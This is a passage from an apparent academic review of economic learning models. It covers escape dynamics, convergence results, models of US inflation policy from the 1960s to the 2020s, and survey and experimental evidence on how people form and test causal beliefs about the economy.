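Past values make no difference in equilibrium, but they roughly halve the wait at the larger gains. A government with the simpler regression has to stop believing in any trade-off before it will cut inflation to zero. With past values, it can go on believing that inflation lowers unemployment for a while, as long as the coefficients on current and past inflation add up to about zero. That belief takes a less unusual run of shocks to produce. (Cho and colleagues also calculated a much smaller S for this version. Williams later reported that the method behind that number misapplied a theorem, but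 the simulated waits do not depend on it.)

*Escape Dynamics in Learning Models* (Williams, 2018) extends the theory to a broad class of linear models and shows that many of them have no dramatic escapes. In one example, a monopolist estimates its demand curve with a constant gain. Its price repeatedly jumps up and then drifts back to the equilibrium level when shocks to cost and demand are correlated, but not when they are independent. Recurrent escapes therefore require, in addition to a constant gain, some feedback that reinforces a departure once it has begun, as the flattening slope does for Sargent's government.

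### Learning that cycles

In an escape, unusual shocks push beliefs away from a stable equilibrium. But under some learning rules the equilibrium is unstable, and beliefs cycle even without such shocks.

Sargent and Williams showed in 2005 that the classical government's expectations about drift can keep its beliefs from settling at the equilibrium, and QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* reproduces the result. The government believes that its intercept and slope both drift at random, and it estimates them with a Kalman filter, which uses each forecast error to update both coefficients. The size of each update depends on how much drift the government expects in each coefficient. Constant-gain least squares corresponds to one particular expectation. If the government expects the slope's drift to have 30 percent less variance than that, its beliefs circle the equilibrium, and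 inflation swings between the Nash and Ramsey outcomes. The cycle continues however small the gain becomes. Expecting less drift in the intercept does not have this effect.

The economy and the regression equation are the same in all these cases. E-stability therefore implies stability only under least squares and similar rules, and a modest change in how the government updates its estimates can make the equilibrium unstable.

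Learning by the public can also fail to converge. *Convergence to Rational Expectations in Learning Models* (2021) studies a simple economy in which money is the only way to save and the money supply grows at a constant rate. People's inflation forecasts affect actual inflation, and if people react too strongly to recent errors, they may never learn the rational-expectations steady state, the inflation rate that would prevail if everyone forecast correctly. The paper derives an upper limit on the gain, the strength of this reaction, that guarantees convergence.

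### General results on convergence

Most general theorems about learning with a wrong model concern Bayesian agents who think their model's parameters are fixed. Such agents do not discount old data, so the theorems do not cover the recurrent escapes that occur when a government learns with constant gain.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if these agents' behavior converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that behavior converges, or that learning can reach every equilibrium. Some equilibria require an agent to mix two actions in exact proportions, and an agent who always picks the better-looking action has no reason to do that. Esponda and Pouzo show that agents who care only about the current period can still converge to any given equilibrium if their choices include small mistakes that vanish over time.

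The monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 never settles on one price, because no constant price is an equilibrium. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a similar example has no such steady state.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) handles these cases by tracking the share of periods in which the agent has used each action. Over time, the shares move toward whatever action looks best given the data so far. If two actions look equally good, the shares may move toward either, so the paper describes them with a differential inclusion, a differential equation that allows more than one direction at some points. For agents who care only about the current period, the resting points are the Berk-Nash equilibria under a condition that many applications satisfy. In the monopolist's case, the price keeps switching, but the low price's share of periods approaches 35/36. If this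 share rises above 35/36, the high price looks better and the share falls again. Similarly, the dieter never settles on one habit, but the share of time she takes the supplement approaches its equilibrium value.

Even after the agent settles on an action, several wrong models may fit the resulting data equally well. If the models make different predictions, chance keeps shifting the odds between them, and the agent will at times strongly favor each one. The action can last only if the agent would still choose it at those times. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) call an action that meets this requirement a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium and prove that learning can settle only on actions of this kind.

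The requirement does not rule out the bank that was equally unsure about the natural-rate model and the model with a full trade-off, because the two models make the same predictions at the policy the bank chooses.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) further narrows the possible outcomes for agents who consider a continuous range of parameter values. Beliefs may concentrate on a subset of the best-fitting values, and the paper proves that learning can settle only on actions that are optimal under some belief confined to that subset. The result also holds for correctly specified models, so it rules out some self-confirming equilibria as outcomes of learning. The paper also characterizes the actions that learning reaches whenever the agent's initial beliefs favor the corresponding subset.

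## Evidence from US inflation policy

US inflation rose by more than 9 percentage points between 1963 and 1981 and fell back to about 2 percent by 1985 (Primiceri, *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, 2005). Sargent's book on the episode gives two accounts of why inflation fell. In the "triumph" account, policymakers came to accept that only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, so they committed to keeping inflation low. In the "vindication" account, they never learned this and kept re-estimating a Phillips curve without expectations. Data from the 1960s and 1970s changed its coefficients until the estimates implied that low inflation was the best policy.

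The timing of the fall in inflation is hard to explain on either account. Cogley and Sargent (2004) point out in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* that the evidence for the natural-rate theory was already strong by the early 1970s, because inflation had risen and unemployment had not fallen. Yet inflation stayed high for another decade. Early attempts to fit the vindication account to the data, including Sargent's own, had the same problem with timing. The governments in these models should have cut inflation much sooner than the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, did.

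### Working back from policy to beliefs

Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004), in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, obtained a much better fit by estimating how quickly the government expected the Phillips curve to change. In their model's true economy, only surprise inflation affects unemployment. The government leaves out expectations and uses the classical fit, adding two past values each of inflation and unemployment. Like the government whose beliefs moved in cycles, it expects its coefficients to drift and updates them with a Kalman filter, in this case every month. It then chooses the inflation rate that looks best given its targets of 2 percent inflation and 1 percent unemployment.

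The government's beliefs in 1960 come from a regression on data from 1948 to 1959. Sargent and colleagues then use monthly data up to 2003 to estimate the true Phillips curve and the drift that the government expects in each coefficient. They use Bayesian methods, with Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation to measure the uncertainty. In effect, they look for expectations about drift that would have made actual US inflation look optimal to the government each month.

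In the fitted model, the inflation rate the government chooses typically differs from actual inflation by 0.23 percentage points (root mean square). The one-month forecasts of a purely statistical model that uses 13 months of past data have a typical error of 0.36 points. The fitted model also forecasts inflation two and four years ahead better than the statistical model does. However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the estimates use the whole sample, including the disinflation.

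The government's beliefs change much as the vindication account requires. It sees almost no trade-off in early 1964 and a very large one at the end of 1973. By the early 1980s it again thinks it can cut inflation at little cost. Sargent and colleagues calculate what would have happened if these beliefs had stopped changing at various dates, with the same shocks:

| Government keeps its beliefs from | Inflation afterwards |
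|---|---|
| January 1964 | Avoids much of both run-ups in the 1970s |
| December 1973 | Stays around 10 percent |
| October 1979 | Falls to 5 percent by 1986, then tends to rise |

The weakness of this result is that it requires the government to expect a lot of drift in the coefficients of its equation. The estimates imply that the government expects the immediate effect of a point of inflation on unemployment to change by about 2.9 points in a typical month, and the intercept by about 51 points. Such a government gives very little weight to old data. When Sargent and colleagues instead estimate the drift from how well the government's equation explains unemployment, they find much less of it. With only this much expected drift, the model reproduces neither inflation peak of the 1970s.

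The large drift therefore serves to explain policy, and nothing in the main estimation penalises the government's beliefs for forecasting unemployment badly. A stricter test would compare the forecasts implied by those beliefs with those the Fed's staff prepared for its policy committee. In defence of their estimate, Sargent and colleagues cite research showing that the staff's main model changed considerably between 1996 and 2003, including its estimate of the cost of lowering inflation. They also read the committee's transcripts as showing a preoccupation with the latest data. This is good evidence that the Fed often revised its views, but not that it expected changes as large as those Sargent and colleagues estimate.

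The estimate of κ, the immediate effect of surprise inflation on unemployment, is 0.0008 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If surprises hardly matter, leaving expectations out of the Phillips curve does almost no harm. The model's government goes wrong mainly because it expects the economy's coefficients to drift rapidly when they are constant, so it mistakes chance movements for a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that mistaken beliefs caused the inflation than to Sargent's original explanation of the mistake.

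### Why disinflation looked expensive

By the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment had almost stopped moving together, which is when the direction of fit matters most. The classical fit implied that cutting inflation would barely raise unemployment, while the Keynesian fit implied that it would raise unemployment a lot.

Cogley and Sargent estimate the cost of lowering inflation by one point and keeping it there for two years. The figures are percentages of one year's GDP:

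| Fit and type of Phillips curve | End of 1970 | End of 1975 | End of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynesian, long-run trade-off possible | 30 | 58 | 64 |
| Keynesian, no long-run trade-off | 61 | 25 | 23 |
| Classical, long-run trade-off possible | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Classical, no long-run trade-off | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direction of fit matters far more here than whether the model allows a permanent trade-off. Policymakers who accepted the natural rate but used the Keynesian fit would still have concluded that disinflation required a very large rise in unemployment.

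Primiceri uses this to explain the whole episode. In his model, policymakers control unemployment, and inflation responds to the gap between unemployment and the natural rate. They know this structure but have to estimate the natural rate and the coefficients, and they give less weight to older data. Their initial beliefs, taken from data for 1948–60, are that the natural rate is 4.7 percent and that only about half of any excess inflation persists from one quarter to the next. In the true economy, all of it persists unless unemployment rises above the natural rate.

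At first these beliefs make policymakers too optimistic. If they believe that half of excess inflation disappears every quarter, they expect 4 points of it to shrink to a quarter of a point within a year without any action. If the natural rate is really 6 percent, policymakers who hold unemployment at 5 percent think they are restraining inflation slightly when they are raising it.

Later, policymakers become too pessimistic about how much unemployment reduces inflation. When they let unemployment rise to 6 percent, they think it is 1.3 points above the natural rate, but inflation does not fall. They conclude that unemployment has little effect on inflation, so they put off fighting inflation. By then they have also learned that inflation is persistent, so any reduction they achieve will last. Once new shocks lead them to raise their estimate of unemployment's effect even slightly, a sharp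 disinflation looks worthwhile.

Primiceri estimates nine parameters of his model by maximum likelihood, using quarterly data for 1960–2002. After allowing for the number of parameters, the model fits better than standard statistical models of inflation and unemployment. Its policy variable also resembles the real interest rate, although he uses no interest-rate data. In 3,000 simulations, the model generally reproduces the size and length of the US inflation, and unemployment peaks after inflation, as it did in the US.

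In the simulations, inflation would have risen much less if policymakers had misjudged only the natural rate and known everything else about the Phillips curve. If they had known how strongly unemployment affects inflation but still had to learn the natural rate and the persistence of inflation, the episode would have been shorter and without the sudden disinflation.

Expectations in the main model don't respond separately to a change in policy, which is an important limitation. An announced disinflation therefore raises unemployment as much as an unexpected one, which natural-rate theorists would dispute. Primiceri also tries a version with forward-looking expectations, but Sargent and colleagues report that it fits substantially worse.

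Cogley and Sargent give another reason for the delay, one that holds even if policymakers had largely accepted the natural-rate theory. The central bank in their model weighs three Phillips curves. The first allows a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the second only a temporary one, and in the third, only surprise inflation affects unemployment. The bank estimates the first two by the Keynesian fit and updates the probability of each model every quarter. Cogley and Sargent choose the bank's objectives and starting probabilities, take its initial estimates from data for 1948–59, and feed it actual data up to 2002.

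The bank initially assigns a 1 percent probability to the surprise-only model, under which zero inflation is always the best policy. This probability rises to about 50 percent by 1973 and almost 100 percent by 1975, yet the bank continues to choose high inflation. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of the Keynesian models predicts that unemployment would grow without limit under a permanent policy of zero inflation. The expected loss in that model is infinite, so even a tiny probability on the model makes the overall expected loss from that policy infinite. The bank therefore lowers inflation slowly. At the end of 1979, it plans to reduce inflation from 9.75 to 6.25 percent over two years. By the 1990s, the Keynesian models no longer predict unlimited growth in unemployment, and the bank can aim for low inflation.

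A central bank can reasonably guard against an unlikely depression, but the model's bank does so to an extreme. A real central bank would abandon zero inflation long before unemployment exploded. The model's bank also evaluates each policy as if it would last forever, even though it revises its policy every quarter. Discounting the future more heavily hardly changes the result unless the discount rate is about 45 percent a quarter. The bank's choices can also be strange. In 1975 it briefly chooses an inflation rate that Cogley and Sargent compare with Britain's peak of 32 percent.

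### Which direction of fit policymakers used

Two reports from the time favor the Keynesian direction, since both treated unemployment as the instrument and inflation as the result. The 1972 *Economic Report of the President*, which Primiceri quotes, described inflation as "impervious to variations in the rate of unemployment". The 1979 report said that two recessions had brought only limited relief from inflation.

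Leading policy economists reasoned in the same way. In a 1978 collection edited by Arthur Okun and George Perry, one of Perry's equations implied that an extra point of unemployment for three years would lower inflation by only 0.7 points. At 2.5 percent of GDP for each point of unemployment, the conversion that Cogley and Sargent use, lowering inflation by one point would then cost about 11 percent of a year's GDP. Okun's own summary of the research put it at 10 percent. Economists at the time thus did think disinflation was very costly, but their figure was less than half of even the lowest Keynesian estimate in the table. (The definitions are not quite the same.)

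Statistical evidence on the direction of fit is mixed. When the government in Sargent and colleagues' model uses the Keynesian fit, the typical error in tracking inflation rises from 0.23 to 0.48 points. But Cogley and Sargent note that Sargent's earlier work tracked inflation better with the Keynesian fit. These comparisons depend heavily on what the government is assumed to expect about drift, so the documents seem a better guide to what policymakers believed.

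Policymakers did not necessarily use the regression that best described the economy. Rondina (2017), in *Model Uncertainty and the Direction of Fit*, adds classical versions of the first two models to Cogley and Sargent's three. From the mid-1960s, the data quickly favor models with a steep or vertical Phillips curve, which imply that inflation should be low and stable. Adding the classical versions does not change the cautious policy, however, because the models that predict disaster still have the most influence on it.

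Rondina also extends the comparison to 2016. The cautious policy still matches the pattern of actual inflation when she uses consumer prices, but not when she uses the GDP deflator, the broader price index used in Cogley and Sargent's study. With the deflator, the recommended inflation rate stays at the target from the late 1980s onward.

### The role of the self-confirming equilibrium

Later studies do not support Sargent's original view that high inflation was the economy's equilibrium and the disinflation of the 1980s an escape from it. Sargent and colleagues estimate inflation of only 2.24 percent in the self-confirming equilibrium, against 2 percent in the Ramsey outcome, so high inflation is a departure from equilibrium. When they set κ to 1 instead of its estimated value, equilibrium inflation is about 10 percent, but the government changes its beliefs so readily that inflation never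 stays there for long.

Primiceri's self-confirming equilibrium also has low inflation. If the natural rate is constant, policymakers in this equilibrium have correct beliefs about the economy. Inflation is high because policymakers start with wrong estimates, and the disinflation brings the economy back toward equilibrium. Since these policymakers have the right model and only need to learn its coefficients, the good fit of Primiceri's model isn't evidence that a misspecified model trapped the Fed. Cogley and Sargent do not use self-confirming equilibrium, and they do not assume that any of their three models is true.

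### Explanations without mistaken beliefs

Some economists attribute the inflation to bad luck, since shocks to the economy were larger in the 1960s and 1970s than later. Primiceri replies that the estimated shocks were too small to explain inflation that was so high and lasted so long. In one of his simulations, inflation still rises and falls after he removes almost all random shocks, because the government's initial beliefs are enough to produce that pattern. Shocks are much more important in the account by Sargent and colleagues, but they act mainly by changing the government's beliefs, so this account combines bad luck with government error.

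The Fed's aims may also have changed, especially when Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. Primiceri tests this by letting the inflation target and the weight on unemployment change at the end of that year. Both estimates fall, but neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.50 and 0.34). A model with changing aims and no learning about the Phillips curve's coefficients also fits less well than his main model, after allowing for the number of parameters. But the estimated changes are imprecise, so they don't rule out a substantial change in the Fed's aims.

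Kydland and Prescott's credibility problem could have produced high inflation even if the government had the right model. In this explanation, inflation rose because the natural rate of unemployment rose. Nash inflation in the policy game is κU*, so with κ = 1 the natural rate would have to rise by 9 points to explain the 9-point rise in inflation. Primiceri adds that the theory predicts unemployment will rise before inflation, but it peaked afterwards. He also finds it unclear what changed in the early 1980s to solve the problem. Finally, the theory requires the Fed to have wanted unemployment below the natural rate. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, doubted that it wanted unemployment far below that rate, and Primiceri's estimates put the unemployment target close to the natural rate.

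### The inflation of the 2020s

From 2021 through 2024, US prices rose 10 percentage points more than the Fed's target implied, according to Reis (2026). The Fed did not start raising interest rates until 2022. Sargent and Williams asked in 2025 why it waited, and QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* explains their answer and reproduces part of it.

Sargent and Williams's artificial Fed regresses inflation on past inflation and the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. It learns and chooses policy as Sargent's earlier governments did, except that it sets an interest rate. By 2019 it estimates that inflation fades quickly and responds only weakly to the output gap. A burst of inflation therefore looks temporary, and reducing it seems to require a large fall in output. Sargent and Williams add that the early figures for 2020–23 made output look further below its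 sustainable level than later revisions did.

At least some policymakers held such views. Janet Yellen, a former Fed chair, said in 2019 that the slope of the Phillips curve had "diminished very significantly since the 1960s" and that inflation had become much less persistent.

In QuantEcon's version, which uses revised data, the artificial Fed's recommended interest rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate from 1991 to 2025. This overstates the model's accuracy, because each quarter's calculation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalises large changes, so even a poor model would stay fairly close. A more informative test gives the artificial Fed its beliefs from 2000, when inflation seemed more persistent and the Phillips curve steeper. With those beliefs, it recommends a rate well above 4 percent before the real Fed had changed its rate at all.

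Part of the delay is built into the model, however. Following Sargent and Williams, QuantEcon stops the artificial Fed from learning in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic figures are so extreme. The artificial Fed's estimate of persistence jumps when learning resumes in 2022, the year the real Fed began to tighten, so the match in timing partly reflects when the modelers chose to resume learning.

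Sargent and Williams also ask whether the Fed's beliefs were a result of its earlier success. In their model, inflation fades faster when the Fed reacts to it more strongly. With QuantEcon's parameter values, 99 percent of a rise in inflation remains in the next period if the Fed raises its interest rate by 1.05 points for each point of inflation, 85 percent remains if it raises the rate by 1.5 points, and 50 percent remains if it raises the rate by 3 points. A Fed that treats its regression as a fixed feature of the economy will not see that its own policy makes inflation fade faster. The regression also treats the output gap as exogenous, although policy influences it, and under some conditions this makes the Phillips curve look flatter when the Fed reacts more strongly.

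QuantEcon calls this a self-confirming equilibrium because the beliefs match the data as long as policy stays tough. But the calculation takes the strength of the Fed's reaction as given. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a tough policy would also have to look best to a Fed that thinks inflation will fade by itself, and the interest-rate calculation suggests that such a Fed would react less. The argument therefore seems to fit a cycle better than an equilibrium, since successful policy encourages the belief that inflation will fade by itself, and that belief would then weaken the policy.

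Other explanations of the surge do not assume that the Fed had a wrong model. In *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy* (2025), Coibion and Gorodnichenko argue that supply shocks and the public's unanchored expectations can explain much of it through an ordinary expectational Phillips curve. Their argument is compatible with Sargent and Williams's account of why the Fed was slow to respond. Sargent and Williams also acknowledge a fiscal explanation for the same policy. Menon's *Keeping up with the Curve* (2026) reverses the roles in a model of the postwar US. Policymakers act optimally, and the public tries to learn from their decisions whether the policymakers' goals are changing.

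According to Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment*, Christina and David Romer argued in 2024 that the Fed had begun to interpret its employment goal more aggressively. Their evidence includes a September 2021 speech in which John Williams, a member of the Fed's policy committee, said that demand for workers was very high but that there was still a long way to go to reach maximum employment. The speech may reflect a more ambitious goal, as the Romers think, but John Williams could also have had the old goal and overestimated how many more people could work without raising inflation. That would be a mistaken belief of the kind Sargent and Williams describe.

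## Whether people hold such models and notice the error

Economists usually have to infer policymakers' causal beliefs from their policies, but they can simply ask the public. Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, surveyed about 2,200 US households and 1,100 experts, mostly academic economists, in 2019. Each person forecast inflation and unemployment twice, first without a shock and then with one. In one scenario, the Fed unexpectedly raises its interest rate by half a percentage point, though its view of the economy has not changed. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect that the person expects:

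| Expected effect of the rate rise | Households | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation rises | 57% | 19% |
| Inflation falls | 30% | 72% |
| Unemployment rises | 51% | 72% |
| Unemployment falls | 33% | 15% |

Most households therefore expect higher interest rates to raise inflation, the opposite of what textbooks teach. *People's understanding of inflation* (Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva, 2024) again found this belief among almost 57 percent of 2,264 US respondents in the spring of 2024. Only 13 percent gave the textbook answer for both inflation and unemployment. *What Households Think Monetary Policy Does* (Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 25,000 households about unexpected rate changes of one, two or five percentage points, and about two thirds expected higher rates to raise inflation.

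### Do households reverse a causal arrow?

Households that think higher interest rates raise inflation most often explained this to Grigoli and colleagues by saying that businesses pass the extra cost of their loans on to customers and that loans themselves cost more. These households are right that interest rates affect prices, but they disagree with the textbook about the sign of the effect. They have some support in the data, since prices often rise in the first year after a rate increase, a pattern economists call the price puzzle. Their reasoning differs from the reversed arrows that Spiegler studies. Central banks raise interest rates when inflation is high, so someone who treats the interest rate as exogenous could see the two rise together and conclude that high rates cause inflation.

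The wording of the questions also matters. Binetti and colleagues asked what happens to inflation after interest rates rise, so a respondent could answer "it increases" from having seen the two move together. Andre and colleagues ruled this out by telling people that the Fed's view of the economy had not changed, and 57 percent still said inflation would increase. So the answer seems to reflect a belief about causes, but neither survey shows how many people have cause and effect backwards.

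The unemployment answers are a more direct test of Spiegler's main example. In the graph a → π ← y, monetary policy has no effect on output, so someone who believed it would expect no change in unemployment after the rate rise. Only 16 percent of households and 12 percent of experts gave that answer. The experts' answers look more like the graph a → y → π, in which policy affects inflation through output. They mostly thought of higher rates discouraging spending and investment, with weaker demand then holding prices down. That graph also makes forecasts sluggish, but only if the experts leave out every other route from policy to inflation, and the survey did not ask whether they do.

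Households don't seem to have much of a Phillips curve in mind at all. Binetti and colleagues asked people to pick the two most important causes of inflation from a list of seven:

| Cause | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Government spending, debt and taxation | 67% |
| Higher production costs | 43% |
| The Federal Reserve | 31% |
| Politicians and political interests | 22% |
| Businesses | 15% |
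| The labor market | 13% |
| Households spending more | 10% |

Respondents rarely associated inflation with a good economy and generally thought policymakers could reduce it without raising unemployment. This fits the theory poorly, because the data determine the sign of each effect in a causal graph, and anyone who fitted an arrow from output to inflation in Spiegler's economy would find that the two rise together. Households who associate inflation with bad times either have not fitted such a graph or have learned from periods like 2021–22, when supply problems raised prices and hurt the economy at the same time.

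Their belief about interest rates may not confirm itself either. Grigoli and colleagues gave randomly chosen respondents different facts about the economy and used the resulting changes in expectations to estimate the effect on spending plans. People who expected higher inflation planned to spend less. So a household that thinks a rate rise is inflationary cuts its spending, which would tend to push inflation down. (The survey covers only households' own plans, and the effect is close to zero among people with little financial knowledge who do not know what the Fed does.)

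The theory also assumes that people have one graph and keep it. Households predicted less inflation when Andre and colleagues drew their attention to the demand side before asking about the rate rise. Andre and colleagues conclude that people may build a model "on the fly" from whatever comes to mind. Binetti and colleagues had less success with a short video about the trade-off between inflation and economic activity. It made people slightly more willing to accept that inflation can come from good developments, but it did not change which policies they supported.

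### The difficulty of measuring a graph

Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 experts to explain the recent surge in inflation in their own words, then turned the answers into causal graphs. Households gave simpler explanations than experts did and focused more on supply, and many blamed political causes.

Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the graphs depend heavily on who codes the answers. When one research assistant drew an arrow between two factors, a second assistant drew the same arrow 77 percent of the time. The two produced identical graphs for 51 percent of the answers. When one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21 percent of the time.

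This matters because the theory's predictions come from the missing arrows. If someone writes that energy prices and government spending caused the inflation, the resulting graph has an arrow from each cause to inflation but none between the causes. Read literally, the graph implies that energy prices and government spending are independent, a pattern that can lead to systematic bias. But the respondent may just not have mentioned how the two are related. Asking people to draw the graph doesn't help much. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang (2025), people's drawings predicted neither their choices nor the causal effects they reported, while the reported effects predicted choices well.

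Ellis and Thysen show that an analyst could instead infer a person's causal graph from how often they take each action as the data change. For example, a doctor who stops prescribing a drug when only the relation between plaque and tangles changes must think that relation matters. The method recovers the outside factors that the person adjusts for and the shortest causal chains from the action to the outcome. But it relies on people fitting their graphs to data without mistakes, and in experiments they make quite large ones.

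### How well people learn from data

In Spiegler's theory, people estimate every relation in their graph correctly and go wrong only in combining them. Ambuehl and colleagues review laboratory evidence on whether people estimate such relations correctly, and it is mixed. When each variable has only two values, many subjects perceive causal effects about a quarter as large as those in the data. With continuous variables, subjects' average estimates of slopes are about right, though individual estimates vary a lot.

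People also see effects that are not there. In a typical experiment, subjects learn that 80 of 100 patients who took a medication recovered, as did 16 of 20 who did not take it. The recovery rate is 80 percent in both groups, but the average subject concludes that the medication works. A person who makes this mistake could buy the dieter's useless supplement without having a wrong causal graph.

People learn the graph itself more easily in some settings than in others. Subjects who could freely intervene on a three-variable system picked the right graph out of two 87 percent of the time. In another experiment, subjects who watched 50 trials without intervening did no better than chance at picking the right graph out of five. The public watching a central bank is more like the second group, though it may have more data and some prior knowledge.

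People often mistakenly add a direct arrow from X to Z when the true structure is a chain X → Y → Z. Extra arrows don't distort beliefs in Spiegler's theory, so evidence that people learn graphs badly does not by itself support the theory.

*Choice with Competing Models* bears more directly on whether people notice a wrong graph. In each round of this experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), two advisers recommend different investments. Each adviser has a causal model of how the investment, the payoff and two other variables are related, and one or both models may be wrong. Subjects can check the models against 18 charts of correlations before they choose an adviser.

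About three fifths of the subjects consistently rejected wrong models. Another fifth caught only errors that showed up in a simple correlation between two variables, and missed those that required holding a third variable fixed. The last fifth made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference, which suggests that the people who failed lacked the ability rather than the motivation. (The 2025 paper states this conclusion the other way round, but Ambuehl and colleagues' later survey gives it as here.)

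These results suggest that, of Spiegler's two graphs, a → π ← y would be easier to reject, because it implies that policy and output are uncorrelated, which one chart would refute. To refute a → y → π, a person has to see that policy still predicts inflation when output is held fixed, and a fifth of the subjects could spot only the simpler kind of error. But the experiment made criticism unusually easy, because subjects knew that the models might be wrong, had a rival model in front of them and could look at clean charts of the relevant correlations.

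Without that help, a story can be persuasive. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, find that causal stories supplied by the experimenters change subjects' decisions in ways that rational learning cannot explain. Subjects differ widely in how they respond to the same story, partly because they also build their own models. Ambuehl and colleagues caution that in an earlier version of this work, every story ended with advice on what to choose, and the advice had a similar effect without any story.

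### Experiments in which subjects generate the data

Very few experiments test the feedback that the theory depends on. Ambuehl and Huang's 2025 experiment did, by having subjects play a version of the Dieter's Dilemma in which each subject learned from data that their own choices produced.

Only the chain from action to symptom to outcome can explain why a subject would think the action works there. Anyone who believes this chain must also believe that the action makes no difference once the symptom is held fixed, but the subjects did not believe this. Ambuehl and Huang then allowed for people who are unsure which graph is right and average over several. The reported beliefs did not fit that theory either, though they were about three times closer to it than random answers would be.

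The equilibrium predictions did somewhat better. When the experimenters changed the task so that subjects should act more often in equilibrium, subjects did act more often, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. It seems the theory can correctly predict the direction in which behavior changes, even though people do not reason the way it describes.

Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered another experiment, *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, in May 2026, with a planned sample of 1,080 people. The registration gives predictions but no results. Subjects play 80 rounds in which a costly action has no effect on the outcome. In one task, a signal appears if the subject acts or the outcome is good. This task repeats the Dieter's Dilemma, with the absence of the symptom as the signal. In another task, the signal appears only if the subject acts and the outcome is good.

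The second task should produce feedback in the opposite direction. Suppose that the outcome is good half the time and the signal is free of noise. A subject who believes that the action causes the signal and the signal causes the outcome will then perceive these benefits:

| How often the subject acts | Signal needs either one | Signal needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half the time | 0.33 | 0.33 |
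| Always | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the action costs 1/3, subjects in the first task should end up acting about half the time. In the second task, the more often a subject acts, the better the action looks, so subjects should drift toward always acting or never acting. The *Analysis Plan for "Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions"* also includes versions in which the action does work through the signal but the data are the same as for the useless action. If the theory is right that people fit the chain, they should behave the same way whether or not the action works.

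Choosing a variable's value may itself change people's causal models. Fan (2025), in *Choice-induced Misspecified Mental Models*, reports that an earlier experiment found that choosing distorted people's beliefs about the chosen variable's effect, and that selective learning was not the main reason. Someone who sets a variable may therefore misjudge its effect more than an observer would. None of these experiments has subjects forecast inflation in an economy that responds to their forecasts, so they test the general feedback idea but not the Phillips-curve version.

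### How soon the data would reveal the error

The public in Spiegler's model could avoid its mistake by recording average inflation after each action of the central bank. Spiegler's answer to this objection is that forecasters use one model for many purposes and accept that it gets some things wrong. He quotes Stanley Fischer, then vice chairman of the Fed, who said that "every macroeconomic model is a vast simplification of reality", and adds the familiar reply that it takes a model to beat a model.

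This explains why forecasters would keep the model, but not why they would leave its inflation forecast uncorrected. In the example with λ = 1/2 and equally variable noise, they could add a third of the bank's action to that forecast and still use the model for everything else.

Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment still offers some support for Spiegler. One chart showed how investment related to payoff, so subjects could have judged the best investment by eye without any causal model. Few looked at it, and almost nobody relied on it alone. But most subjects found the errors in the models by checking other correlations, which Spiegler's public never does.

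Noise gives the public a better excuse. With all variances equal to 1, its average squared forecast error is only about 5 percent larger than that of a perfect forecaster. Suppose that it regresses its forecast errors on the bank's action, or output on the bank's action, and waits for a t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The equilibrium formulas imply that it would typically need this many periods of data:

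| Variance of Phillips-curve noise η | Forecast per point of a | Periods needed, using forecast errors | Periods needed, using output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 555 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 75 | 38 |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 26 | 21 |

In the middle row, the public would need about 19 years of quarterly forecast errors, or 9 years of quarterly output data, to notice its mistake. It finds large mistakes sooner than small ones, so the errors most likely to last are those that do little harm. In every row, the public would learn faster by testing the assumption behind its forecast than by checking the forecast itself.

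A short record can therefore explain why a real public might make this mistake for a decade or two, but not why the public makes it in the equilibrium, where it has unlimited data. The same data that give the public exact coefficients would also show that output moves with policy.

### Agents who test or replace their models

In several theories, agents can doubt their models, but the theories differ on which errors survive. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2023), Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein assume that people notice only what seems useful under their model. An error then lasts if people see no reason to look at the evidence against it. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a related field study in which seaweed farmers failed to learn about a factor they were not paying attention to.

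On this account, the dieter is unlikely to notice her mistake, because she can learn each relation in her graph from separate records. The same is true of a public that believes a → y → π. But a public that believes a → π ← y has to regress inflation on policy and output together, which requires the covariance of policy and output. Its model implies that this covariance is zero, so the public would have to overlook a contradiction in its own calculations. That is harder to believe than the dieter's failure to compare two variables she never looked at together.

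*Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015) studies a policymaker who keeps re-estimating a model and tests it statistically for misspecification. If the model passes, the policymaker bases policy on it, and if it fails, the policymaker picks another. As the estimates come to change more slowly, one model ends up in use almost all the time. This is the model that would take the most unlikely run of data to fail the test, and it need not be the true one.

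Whether a test detects the error depends on what it checks. Both of Sargent's governments would, in equilibrium, pass a test of whether regression errors are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. The inflation equation of Spiegler's public would also pass, because the public's false assumption is about output and so lies outside that equation.

In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an agent compares the current model with a rival and switches if the rival explains the data sufficiently better. The agent can keep a wrong model forever, even when the rival is the true model, if acting on the wrong model produces data that it predicts accurately and the agent starts with beliefs close to that outcome.

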